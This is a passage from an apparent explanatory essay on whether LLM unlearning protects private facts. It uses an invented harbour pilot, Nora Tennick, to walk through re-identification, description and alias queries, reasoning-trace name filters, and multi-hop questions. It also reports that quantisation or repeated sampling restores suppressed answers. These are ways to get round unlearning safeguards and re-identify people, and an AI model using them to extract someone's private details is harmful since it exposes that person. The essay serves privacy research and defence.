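The 62% is probably too low. No other man on the ZIP code's voter list had Weld's birth date, so only a man missing from the list could have been mistaken for him. If the list lacked 35% of adults, as Barth-Jones estimates, about 61 men of Weld's age were not on it. The chance that none of them shared his birthday was about 85%, so the list alone could not establish that he was the only match.

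*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found fourteen cases in which somebody had actually re-identified people, rather than just estimated that they could. These attacks succeeded for 26% of records on average, but most were small, and the confidence interval ran from about 5% to 48%. Only two of the attacks were on data whose publisher had followed an existing standard for removing identifying details. One of the two concerned health data, and its success rate was 0.013%. According to Barth-Jones, the team in that experiment used an expensive commercial database to try to name about 15,000 hospital patients, and the hospitals confirmed two matches.

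All four reviewers had a professional interest in the subject because they did consulting work on de-identification, and El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) added in *Correction* that El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics. Their count still seems sound, and it is a fair reason not to assume that every unique record has been linked to a name.

The low success rate in the hospital experiment is evidence for removing or blurring quasi-identifiers as well as names. The experiment followed a standard from American health privacy rules that removes eighteen kinds of detail, including everything in a birth date except the year and usually all but the first three digits of a ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that under those rules Weld would have shared his details with about 7,300 other men. Barth-Jones agrees that data stripped only of names and addresses can put people at risk.

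Matches can be reliable when records keep precise details. In 2013 Sweeney's team examined the profiles of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes people's genetic data. *Schneier on Security's Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney used voter lists and other public records to name 241 of these volunteers, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

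A questioner usually has no such confirmation, but can estimate how likely a match is to be correct. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, worked out a method for this. Let *p* be the probability that a random member of a population of *n* people fits a description. Given that at least one person fits, the probability ξ that nobody else does, and the probability κ that a match is correct, are

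$$\xi = (1-p)^{n-1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{np}$$

The second probability is higher because a match can be right by luck. If two people fit the facts, the questioner picks the right one half the time by guessing. For Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, ξ was 58% and κ was 77%.

Estimating *p* is hard for a combination that may occur only once, or not at all, in a small sample. Rocher and colleagues use a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, which separately estimates how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is correlated. This lets it assign a probability to a combination that is missing from the sample. They tested the model on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. When they trained it on 1% samples of American census data, about 5% of the people it gave a more than 95% chance of being unique were not unique.

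This answers much of the objection about incomplete samples. If the hospital data had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. With fifteen demographic attributes, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique, and Rocher and colleagues give the same figure for Americans in general in their abstract. But the questioner would still have to know all fifteen facts about a named person, and the model cannot supply them.

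Researchers also disagree about how much harder it is to single people out in larger datasets. El Emam had estimated that in a dataset of some 20 million people, four points or purchases would single out only about 1%. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, checked his method against the phone records of a million people. Two points singled out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000. From this, his method predicted 30% for the full million, but the measured share was about 70%. The method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double, which makes uniqueness fall as fast as possible as the dataset grows. Farzanehfar and colleagues' own model predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, but they could prove only a lower bound of 22% for four points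 and 87% for five.

Identifying someone still requires a named record, which is probably the best part of the objection. This requirement protects people from strangers who want to name thousands of records at once, although a search-enabled agent may make that search easier. It hardly protects Tennick from a neighbour. Barth-Jones concedes that someone with personal knowledge of a small or isolated population might maintain a nearly perfect register of it for a time. Tennick is the only harbour pilot in Garrowport, so a neighbour could identify her without buying a list.

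### Hiding in a group

A publisher can try to prevent linkage by making a table *k*-anonymous, which means that every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs in at least *k* rows. The publisher replaces exact values with broader ones, such as a birth date with a decade, and deletes rows whose combinations are still too rare. The invented table below, from a clinic in Garrowport, is 2-anonymous because its rarest combination occurs in two rows.

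| Row | Sex | Born | Part of town | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | 1965–1974 | East | Crohn's disease |
| 2 | Female | 1965–1974 | East | Crohn's disease |
| 3 | Female | 1965–1974 | East | Crohn's disease |
| 4 | Male | 1955–1964 | West | Asthma |
| 5 | Male | 1955–1964 | West | Diabetes |

Suppose a colleague of Tennick's knows that she attends the clinic, lives in the east of the town and is about 55. The colleague can narrow her record down to the first three rows but cannot tell which is hers. All three rows list the same illness, so the colleague still learns what illness she has.

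Mixing illnesses within each group would help only against people who know nothing else. Anyone who knows that a man in the second group has never had asthma can conclude that he has diabetes. Narayanan and Shmatikov mention both weaknesses, the lack of variety within a group and the questioner's background knowledge, and add that *k*-anonymity fails completely on data with many columns. Most Netflix subscribers had no close neighbour in the whole dataset, so the publisher would have had to blur the ratings until they were useless for the contest. The publisher must also decide in advance which columns count as quasi-identifiers, a step that later definitions such as differential privacy don't require.

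Still, *k*-anonymity changes the combination of facts. If the clinic's table had a column for jobs, the clinic could not print "harbour pilot", since that would put Tennick in a group of one. It would have to write something like "port worker". Deleting names removes one column but leaves the sex, birth date, part of town and job, and in Garrowport the job is enough to identify Tennick. An entity key also leaves this combination in place.

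## Questions that use a description or alias instead of the name

Anyone in Garrowport can tell who "the harbour pilot" is. A language model can do the same only if training has connected the job, the woman and the illness in its weights. Unlearning should break those connections, but most methods start from the name, and several recent experiments have measured how much they fail to remove.

### How the name gets into the weights

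An unlearning method needs a forget set, and the easiest way to collect one is to search for the name. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, turn this into a definition. Let *D* be the training texts and *g(x)* the list of people, places and other entities that software finds in a text *x*. For a target *t*, the forget set is

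$$D_f = \{x \in D : t \in g(x)\}$$

They concede that this method may miss texts that refer to the target only implicitly, but defend it as precise and free of noise. For Nora Tennick, the set would include the harbour's staff list but not her columns under the name Nell Garrow, or a forum post about "our harbour pilot" and her Crohn's disease.

The training depends even more on the name. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Yamashita and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond mostly to names the model recognizes, and others mostly to invented names. For the target's name, the training weakens the first group and strengthens the second, so that the model processes the name like an unfamiliar one. The input is the name alone,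 and the method uses only the activations for the name's last piece. The change might carry over to "the harbour pilot in Garrowport" if the model handles both in the same way, but the training isn't designed to achieve that.

Training can also teach the model to answer differently when a question contains the name. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing a fact from hiding it among false ones, which they call obfuscation. They tested an older method, WHP+, that replaces the names in passages about other people with the target's name and trains the model on the result. The model then usually gives wrong answers to open questions about the target. When Sun and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about ten people it was supposed to forget, it answered "yes" every time, whether or not that was correct. It did not do this when the questions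 left out those names.

A user could discover this by asking whether Nora Tennick is an astronaut. Like ChatGPT's error message, the answer would reveal that somebody had given her name special treatment.

The WHP+ model also retained some of the facts. Given five options, it chose the correct one 36.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the original model and 20% for guessing. For one pair of people, it did better after the training (72%) than before (49%).

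Sun and colleagues' own method trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question about the person the same probability. After training, the model answered 18.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly and declined to answer 92.7% of open questions. When the researchers forced it to answer yes or no, it said "yes" to 78% of true statements and to between 58% and 66% of false ones. With only 23 true statements in the test, that difference could easily be due to chance. All these questions contained the person's name, so the tests did not measure how the model responds when a question uses a description instead.

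### Why models recall less without the name

Models were already known to recall facts better in one direction than the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented statements that gave a person's name first and a description second. When later given the description, the models rated the right name no more likely than a random one. In a test on real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

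The likely reason is that a model learns to predict what comes next. A sentence that begins "Nora Tennick is the harbour pilot" teaches it to get from the name to the job, but gives it little practice in getting from the job to the name. This may protect Tennick slightly, but only if nobody writes "Garrowport's harbour pilot, Nora Tennick, said on Monday", with the job first, as newspapers usually do. The weakness also concerns recall from the weights, and a model that has the sentence in its prompt or in a search result can make the connection in either direction.

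*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) measures how leaving out the name affects newer models. Each question states one fact about a person, with "the subject" in place of the name, and offers four other facts. The model has to choose the one that is true of the same person, without being told who that person is. Guessing gives 25% accuracy. As a control, Maharjan and Liu put the name back into the question.

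Their early versions were too easy because models could use clues such as "she", dates from the wrong era and phrases like "Best Actress". In the final version, the wrong options come from people who are the same sex as the correct person and lived within 25 years of them. The people are technology figures, tennis players and actors from Wikipedia. "Famous" means the top tenth by page views, references and article length, and "little-known" means the bottom tenth of those whose articles have at least fifteen sentences.

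| People | GPT-5.4, with name | GPT-5.4, without | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with name | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous actors | 96.8% | 95.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Little-known actors | 77.6% | 56.9% | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| Famous tennis players | 93.4% | 87.3% | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| Little-known tennis players | 85.1% | 78.0% | 84.8% | 79.1% |
| Famous technology figures | 97.6% | 92.5% | 98.8% | 96.1% |
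| Little-known technology figures | 89.1% | 76.6% | 91.6% | 80.7% |

The largest drops were for little-known actors, 20.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For famous actors, leaving out the name made almost no difference.

Maharjan and Liu present the drop as a weakness of the models. For privacy, the accuracy that remains matters more. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/4, so

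$$s = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

For little-known actors, this gives GPT-5.4 about 70% with the name and 43% without it. By this rough estimate, a description was enough to answer three-fifths of the questions the model could answer from the name. The estimate is probably too high, since a model can sometimes rule out a wrong option without knowing the person, and an open question would give it no options.

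Smaller models barely showed the effect for obscure people, because they had learned little about those people. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with eight billion parameters, scored about 40% on little-known actors with or without the name. GPT-5.4 scored far higher in both conditions, so the drop was larger in the model that could also recall more from a description. Tennick is much more obscure than anyone in the test, and for now she is probably protected more by how little models have learned about her than by the missing name. That protection may well shrink as models learn more about obscure people.

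### Descriptions after unlearning

Maharjan and Liu then tried to make Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B forget Elon Musk. The forget set was 300 question-and-answer pairs, and the instructions for generating them required his name in each one. They compared three standard methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the true answers less likely. Gradient difference does the same but penalises changes in how the model handles other material. Negative preference optimisation also has this penalty, but makes smaller changes to the weights as the answers become less likely.

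The test includes only the description questions that the original model had answered correctly by working out that the subject was Musk. The original model therefore scores 100%, and guessing still scores 25%.

| Model and method | Correct about Musk | Correct about similar people | Reasoning that named Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 76.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 68.8% | 73.7% | 89.6% |
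| Qwen3-8B, negative preference | 64.9% | 75.8% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 48.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient difference | 40.0% | 52.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, negative preference | 35.0% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

Qwen's accuracy on questions about Musk fell from 100% to between 58% and 69%, still well above guessing. Its accuracy about people it was meant to remember also fell, to between 74% and 77%, so much of the drop was not specific to Musk. Accuracy about him was only 5 to 18 points lower than accuracy about them.

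Llama came closer to forgetting him, but it also lost about half or more of its accuracy on similar people, so the result is better described as damage to the model than as privacy for one person.

Maharjan and Liu call the Qwen result an "illusion of forgetting", since direct recall fell while the descriptions still worked. Direct recall did fall as measured by the perplexity of the true answers, which rises as the model rates them less likely. It went from 2.5 to between 70 and 2,531. But with two of the methods, the overlap between Qwen's own answers and the true ones fell only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.27 and 0.28. With negative preference optimisation it fell to 0.11, but it fell just as far for people the model was supposed to remember. So some of the apparent forgetting was weak even when the question gave the name, which partly explains why the descriptions still worked.

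### A filter on the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In most of the Qwen examples, the supposedly forgotten name appeared in this reasoning. The model identified Musk from the description, wrote his name, and then used the name to recall the second fact.

This suggests running the name filter on the reasoning as well as on the prompt and the answer. For Musk, this would have caught about nine in ten of these cases. Maharjan and Liu repeated the experiment on Qwen for other people, using negative preference optimisation, and found that the result depends on how famous the person is.

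| Person forgotten | Correct from a description | Reasoning that gave the name |
|---|---|---|
| Famous technology figure | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Little-known technology figure | 90.0% | 0% |
| Famous tennis player | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| Little-known tennis player | 60.0% | 0% |
| Famous actor | 36.6% | 76.7% |
| Little-known actor | 62.5% | 0% |

For the little-known people, the model connected the two facts without writing the name, so a filter that searched its reasoning for the name would have caught nothing. Little-known people are also the most likely to need such a filter. Public figures have less claim to keep their careers out of a chatbot's answers, and the typical person who makes a privacy request is more like Tennick.

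The figures for little-known people are uncertain. The benchmark has on average only about 8 to 11 questions for each of them, and Maharjan and Liu removed those the original model got wrong. The model may also have chosen some answers because the two facts sounded alike, for example because both concerned Indian cinema. Maharjan and Liu think the link to an obscure name is too weak for the name to appear. But if they chose the questions as they did for Musk, the original model had written these names before the unlearning training. Unlearning would then have removed the name from the reasoning but left the connection between the facts, which a filter that looks for the name would miss.

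A developer might try to prevent the model from writing the name at all. Maharjan and Liu took 50 description questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, so writing the name clearly helps the model, but it could still answer most of the questions without doing so.

### Suppressing a direction instead of a string

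If a model can reach a person by several routes, a developer could try to block the point where they meet. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, attempt this with a method called ERUF. They run many prompts about the target through the model, then many about other people, and record the activations. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *v*, a pattern that is stronger when the text concerns the target. A small add-on then reduces that pattern wherever it is unusually strong. If *h* is the activation at some layer and *v* has length 1, the add-on in effect replaces *h* with

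$$h' = h - \sigma\big(b(z - \tau)\big)\,(v^\top h)\,v$$

Here *z* measures how strongly *h* points along *v*, in standard deviations from the usual level, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Mahmood and colleagues set τ = 3 and *b* = 1.6. The add-on removes about 4% of the pattern at *z* = 1, half at *z* = 3 and about 96% at *z* = 5. Finally, they train a small set of extra weights to reproduce the suppressed behaviour, so the model no longer needs the add-on.

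The formula contains no name, so if "Nell Garrow" or "the harbour pilot in Garrowport" produces the same pattern as "Nora Tennick", the add-on weakens all three. The name still matters earlier on, because the prompts that define the direction are templates with the person's name filled in, and part of the final training specifically makes the name less likely. The direction therefore covers a description only if the model already represents the description and the name alike.

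Mahmood and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with eleven music acts as targets. Some test prompts replaced the name with an alias, a partial name, a description or a placeholder. Others gave clues about related people and works, or asked for a reply in another language. Across all prompts, the original model revealed something about the target 63.9% of the time. The rate was between 54% and 75% after four existing unlearning methods, and 20.2% after ERUF.

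| Type of prompt | Before unlearning | After four existing methods | After ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name given | 77% | 55–85% | 13% |
| Alias or partial name | 89% | 70–94% | 22% |
| Description | 70% | 53–86% | 21% |
| Name masked | 40% | 38–64% | 22% |
| Clues about relations | 79% | 55–91% | 16% |
| Reply in another language | 84% | 71–94% | 33% |

Three of the four existing methods did worse overall than no unlearning at all, partly because the test defines recovery very loosely. It counts a recovery if the answer names the target or contains at least 15% of a list of related keywords, or if the model gives related words a probability of 2% or more, even if it never writes them. One existing method, ReGLU, named the target in 9.6% of its answers, about as often as ERUF (9.5%) and far less often than the original model (32%). Yet ReGLU's recovery rate was 72%, so most of its recoveries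 must come from keywords and probabilities. The better argument for ERUF over ReGLU is that it did much less harm. ReGLU raised the model's perplexity on unrelated text by 51%, while ERUF left it nearly unchanged.

ERUF's results also vary by model. On a smaller Llama model and Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model, it kept the name out of nearly all answers, but the probability of words related to the target rose to about 3 and 11 times its original level, respectively. On Qwen's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, both the name's frequency and the probability of related words fell. Mahmood and colleagues also report that ERUF can suppress musicians who weren't targets, and they do not claim that it deletes anything permanently.

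Tennick would be a harder case than a pop star. Mahmood and colleagues had between 12 and 109 facts about each act, all from Wikipedia and Wikidata. A model trained on only a handful of texts about a harbour pilot may have no distinct pattern for her, or may use the same pattern for harbour pilots in general. The test also mostly measured whether the model brought up the target, while Tennick worries that it will mention an illness without naming her.

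### Asking the model what it knows

Another approach uses ordinary unlearning methods with a better forget set. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) first show why the contents of that set matter. They taught a model ten facts about each of twenty invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then used gradient ascent to remove five of each author's ten. The average probability the model gave to the correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.31 for the five requested facts, to 0.62 for the other five, and to 0.66 for facts about different authors. Forgetting half of what the model knew about a person hardly affected the other half, beyond the damage unlearning also did to facts about other authors.

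Guessing at every fact and description that might apply to Tennick, and adding them all, could harm what the model knows about other people without protecting her any better. When Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the average probability for different authors fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. Because the model had none of those facts to remove, the training seems to have damaged related knowledge.

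Their solution, CONFS, asks the model about the person, giving it only the name, and collects its answers over several attempts. It breaks the answers into single facts and asks follow-up questions where a fact suggests more to ask, such as when a book was published. It then turns the facts into questions and keeps those the model answers consistently. False answers stay in the set if they are consistent, since users would receive them too. On TOFU, 54% of the facts in the set were not among those the researchers had taught the model, compared with 91% when the model just listed questions and answers about the author.

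However, CONFS starts with the name, so it has the same problem of direction. If the model can get from "harbour pilot in Garrowport" to Crohn's disease but not from "Nora Tennick" to either, it will appear to have nothing about her to forget. The developer would conclude that the model is safe, even though a question about the harbour pilot would still reveal her diagnosis.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of the questions by describing the person and asking for the name. Its method, MAGE, needs only a name or a short description from the person making the request, so Tennick would not have to write down her illness to have it removed. The software asks the model about the person ten times, keeps the people, places and works that come up often enough, and asks about each of those in turn. It then generates the questions from the resulting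 network of associations. For Tennick, one question might be who writes the tide column in Garrowport's paper.

Li and colleagues tested MAGE on RWKU, a 2024 benchmark covering 200 famous people. It measures forgetting with fill-in-the-blank prompts, ordinary questions and adversarial prompts, some of which are reverse queries that ask for the name instead of giving it. For eight of these people, MAGE with negative preference optimisation lowered a Llama 2 model's overall recall score from 0.68 to 0.33 and its score on adversarial prompts from 0.68 to 0.37. The score for related people whom the model should have remembered also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40, so the forgetting was again largely indiscriminate. Because the adversarial score combines reverse queries with tricks such as role play, it does not show how well the model resisted descriptions in particular.

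A model can answer a name-free question by connecting the description directly to the fact, as Qwen apparently did with the little-known people in *ShadowBench*. Neither MAGE, which trains the model not to get from a description to a name, nor a conventional forget set, which trains it not to get from a name to a fact, targets that direct connection. A forget set could also include name-free questions, but it would be as incomplete as a filter's list of descriptions.

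### Faces

A photograph can replace the description. Many current models accept images, so a user could upload a picture of Tennick on the quay and ask what illness this woman has. The question would contain no name for a filter to match, and a text-only forget set might not affect how the model responds to her face.

Researchers have begun to test this with CLEAR, a benchmark that adds computer-generated portraits to TOFU's invented authors. Kim and colleagues used it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both text and images. With gradient ascent and a CONFS forget set, the average probability of correct answers fell from 0.18 to 0.01 for the target people, but also from 0.18 to 0.03 for everyone else. Gradient difference preserved this probability for the others but lowered it only to 0.11 for the targets. The scores do not measure how often the model gave the facts from a face alone.

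Blocking a name may also fail in image generators, which can reveal a person's face. A developer can train a generator to ignore the name, but a user might still get a likeness by describing the person or uploading a photograph for the generator to alter.

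## Multi-hop questions that rebuild a suppressed fact

The question about the harbour pilot's illness works only if the model's weights still contain the private fact. But a model can infer a fact that has been completely removed from its weights if that fact follows from others the developer left in place.

Suppose Nora Tennick asks the developer to hide that Tomas Wray is her son, because somebody has threatened her and could find her through his shop. The example also includes her husband, Edmund Wray, and her daughter, Ida Wray, who are both invented too. The developer makes the model forget the sentence "Nora Tennick's child is Tomas Wray". The table shows three ways to work out that fact from the facts that remain.

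| Route | Facts still in the model | Rule that gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | Tomas Wray's mother is Nora Tennick | If she is his mother, he is her child |
| Husband | Nora Tennick's husband is Edmund Wray; Tomas Wray's father is Edmund Wray | A husband's child is also the wife's |
| Sister | Tomas Wray's sister is Ida Wray; Ida Wray's mother is Nora Tennick | Brothers and sisters have the same mother |

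### Cutting every route

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define a stricter goal that takes such routes into account. Let *K* be the facts in the model, *U* the facts that a method removes, and *R* a set of rules like those in the table. The deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*) contains *K* and everything that follows from it when the rules are applied as often as possible. A method deeply unlearns the target *k* if

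$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

In words, nobody can derive the target from the remaining facts with these rules. For Tennick, the developer has to delete the target, the fact in the mother route, and at least one of the two facts in each of the husband and sister routes. The smallest deletion that works therefore removes four facts, and there are four ways to choose them.

Deleting all six facts, or everything the model knows, would also work. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer a minimal set of deletions, in which restoring any one fact would make the target derivable again. Real families offer far more routes to a fact than this example does. In their test data, more than half of the targets had between 6 and 17 different minimal sets, and hiding a single fact could require deleting more than ten.

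They score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that survived. If the developer removes the target, the mother fact and Tennick's marriage, recall is three out of four, or 75%. The target can still be derived through the sister, though. High recall is a sign of progress, but anything below 100% can leave the target fully derivable.

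Wu and colleagues trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, but no method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. At 80% recall, the best result was gradient ascent on Llama 2, which kept 77% of the other facts. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because the largest model had only eight billion parameters.

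The models mainly lost facts about family relationships. After gradient ascent removed one fact about one person, the two Llama models retained more than 80% of the biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, but only about 60% of the other family relationships.

### Facts that only suggest the answer

The rules in the table are less certain than they look. Edmund's son could come from an earlier marriage, and a half-sister may have a different mother. Most of what people infer about each other rests on uncertain clues like these. For example, a model may have learned that Tennick is treasurer of a Crohn's charity and often travels to a hospital with a well-known gut clinic. These facts don't prove her illness, but they are a good reason to suspect it.

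Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, built a test for such clues. They took 200 target facts per model from YAGO3-10, a large database drawn mostly from Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" about related facts, and kept those it affirmed with reasonable confidence. They gave these facts and the confidence levels to a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the target followed from them. They measured forgetting as the relative fall in that rating, so a score of 1 means that the remaining facts no longer support the target at all.

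In one case, the model no longer had high confidence that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. It still had fairly high confidence that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred from those two facts that the firm created the complex. They don't prove it, since an architect can work for a company without designing every building it owns.

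Wei and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model, method and training format. In most of them, the forgetting score fell by at least 20% once the judge could use related facts, and in more than half it fell by over 30%. Many of these drops were small in absolute terms. With plain sentences as the training material for Llama, no method scored above 0.22 even on the target alone, so there was little forgetting to undo. The drop is more telling for negative preference optimisation on Llama with question-and-answer material, where the score fell from 0.69 on the target alone to 0.585 with related facts, while 94% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

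Unlearning looked more effective when the researchers counted only the facts to which the model assigned high confidence than when they also included lower-confidence facts. A developer who checks only high-confidence facts would therefore overestimate how well a person is protected.

### Can the model join the facts itself?

Both of these tests joined the facts outside the unlearned model. Wu and colleagues applied fixed rules, and Wei and colleagues used o4-mini. A real questioner would have to extract each fact separately and then join them. Asking a multi-hop question, which is one that requires joining two or more facts, would take much less effort because the model would join them itself.

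"What illness does Tomas Wray's mother have?" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from Wray to his mother, Tennick, and the second from Tennick to Crohn's disease. A model that writes out its reasoning can name Tennick first, as Qwen named Musk, and then recall the illness from her name, but a model that answers at once has to find both Tennick and the illness before it writes anything. Earlier studies summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models often find the intermediate person, but that later stages of the computation then fail to use the result.

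*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts so that a model could not have memorised the combined answer. After training on these facts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o did well at combining two of them when allowed to write out the steps, but failed when they had to answer directly. They could succeed at answering directly when one of the two facts was real.

The largest models have since improved. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested open models on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, using only facts that each model could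 recall individually. With reasoning switched off, large models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions and at most 12% of the four-hop questions.

Small models do poorly on two-hop questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with eight billion parameters correctly answered about half of a very simple set, and smaller models did worse. Adding 500 tokens (pieces of words) of distracting text to the prompt removed most of the advantage over guessing.

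This weakness gives Tennick little protection. It matters much less when a model writes out its reasoning, and it disappears when the facts are in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues put the facts there under invented names, mixed with sixteen decoy chains, the three large models answered every two-hop question correctly. A former partner who mentions in the question that Tennick is Wray's mother supplies one of the hops.

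### Six ways to ask

Most multi-hop tests of unlearning use simple chains. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues compared six patterns of reasoning, with 500 questions for each, mostly about real people and places. They applied six unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The examples below are invented, and all depend on one suppressed fact, that Tomas Wray's shop is in Garrowport.

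| Pattern | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One fact leads to the next | In which county is Wray's shop? |
| Rule | A general rule applies to one case | Shops in each town on the bay have their own closing day. When does Wray's shop close? |
| Same thing, other label | Whatever is true of a thing is true under any description | In which town does Nora Tennick's son have his shop? |
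| Shared feature | Two things have a property in common | What do Wray's shop and the old lighthouse have in common? |
| Elimination | All but one possibility is ruled out | Wray's shop is in one of the three towns on the bay, but not in Easthaven or Millport. Where is it? |
| Negated consequence | If the consequence is false, so is the premise | A shop on the bay is open on the day when Garrowport's shops close. Could it be Wray's? |

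Models differ in how well they answer such questions to begin with, so Qian and colleagues measure forgetting relative to the original accuracy:

$$\text{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

Forget quality (FQ) is the relative drop in accuracy after unlearning. Llama answered 82.9% of the direct questions correctly before unlearning. If its accuracy falls to 34.0%, FQ is 1 − 34.0/82.9 = 0.59, or 59 on the paper's 100-point scale. A score of 0 means accuracy did not change, and a negative score means it rose.

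The table gives results for four of the methods on Llama. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to memorise the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Attention shifting reduces the model's attention to the important words in the forget set.

| Type of question | Gradient ascent | Negative preference | Task vector | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
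| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | −16.3 |
| Rule | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| Same thing, other label | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| Shared feature | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Elimination | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 71.0 |
| Negated consequence | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | −43.9 |

The task vector method scored 63.5 for forgetting on chains but only 27.6 on questions with a negated consequence. A developer who tested only chains would therefore have overestimated how well the method worked on negated consequences. Gradient ascent did best on negated consequences and worst on elimination, so the hardest pattern to suppress depends on the method.

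Chains do not always get around unlearning, either. In eight of the eighteen combinations of model and method, forgetting scores were higher on chains than on direct questions. One explanation is that a chain fails if any of its links fails, and unlearning often damages the links around the target as well. The negative scores for attention shifting are harder to explain. The method hardly affected direct questions, so the training may have changed how Llama answers certain types of question more than what it knows.

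Qian and colleagues also tested whether suppressed answers could be recovered. Running the model at lower precision, a common way to save memory, restored 85.7% of the direct answers and 88.5% of the multi-hop answers that gradient ascent had suppressed in Llama. Letting the model try each question five times restored 42.4% of the direct answers and 56.3% of the multi-hop answers. Part of that gap may be luck, since five guesses are more likely to include the right answer when a question has only a few plausible answers.

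### Country or continent

A correct answer to a multi-hop question does not always reveal the suppressed fact. In one of the benchmark's examples, the starting fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question is on which continent he held citizenship. The answer, "Europe", leaves about 45 of the world's roughly 195 countries possible. If all countries were equally likely, the answer would supply log<sub>2</sub>(195/45) ≈ 2.1 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify one.

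A model can also get the coarser answer right without knowing the fact. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park et al., 2024) gives an example from a Llama model that had not unlearned anything. Asked which continent the sports team Castres Olympique comes from, the model placed the team in the United Kingdom instead of France and still answered "Europe". Elimination questions have a similar problem. Anyone who knows the three towns on the bay can answer the one about Wray's shop without having heard of Wray.

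Scores on multi-hop questions therefore count partial answers and lucky guesses along with recovered secrets, so they probably overstate how often the exact fact survives. A partial answer can still harm the person concerned. If a chatbot told an employer that Tomas Wray's mother has a chronic gut illness, this could harm Tennick even if the chatbot left out the diagnosis.

### Refusing when one step looks forgotten

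Choi and colleagues proposed an early remedy called MUNCH, which checks multi-hop questions without changing the model's weights. GPT-4o splits each question into smaller ones, and the model from before unlearning answers them. MUNCH then measures how unlikely each answer is under the unlearned model and refuses to respond if any score exceeds a threshold.

For the question about Wray's mother, the smaller questions would be who she is and what illness that person has. The original model would answer "Nora Tennick" and "Crohn's disease". Unlearning has made the second answer very unlikely, so the user would get a refusal.

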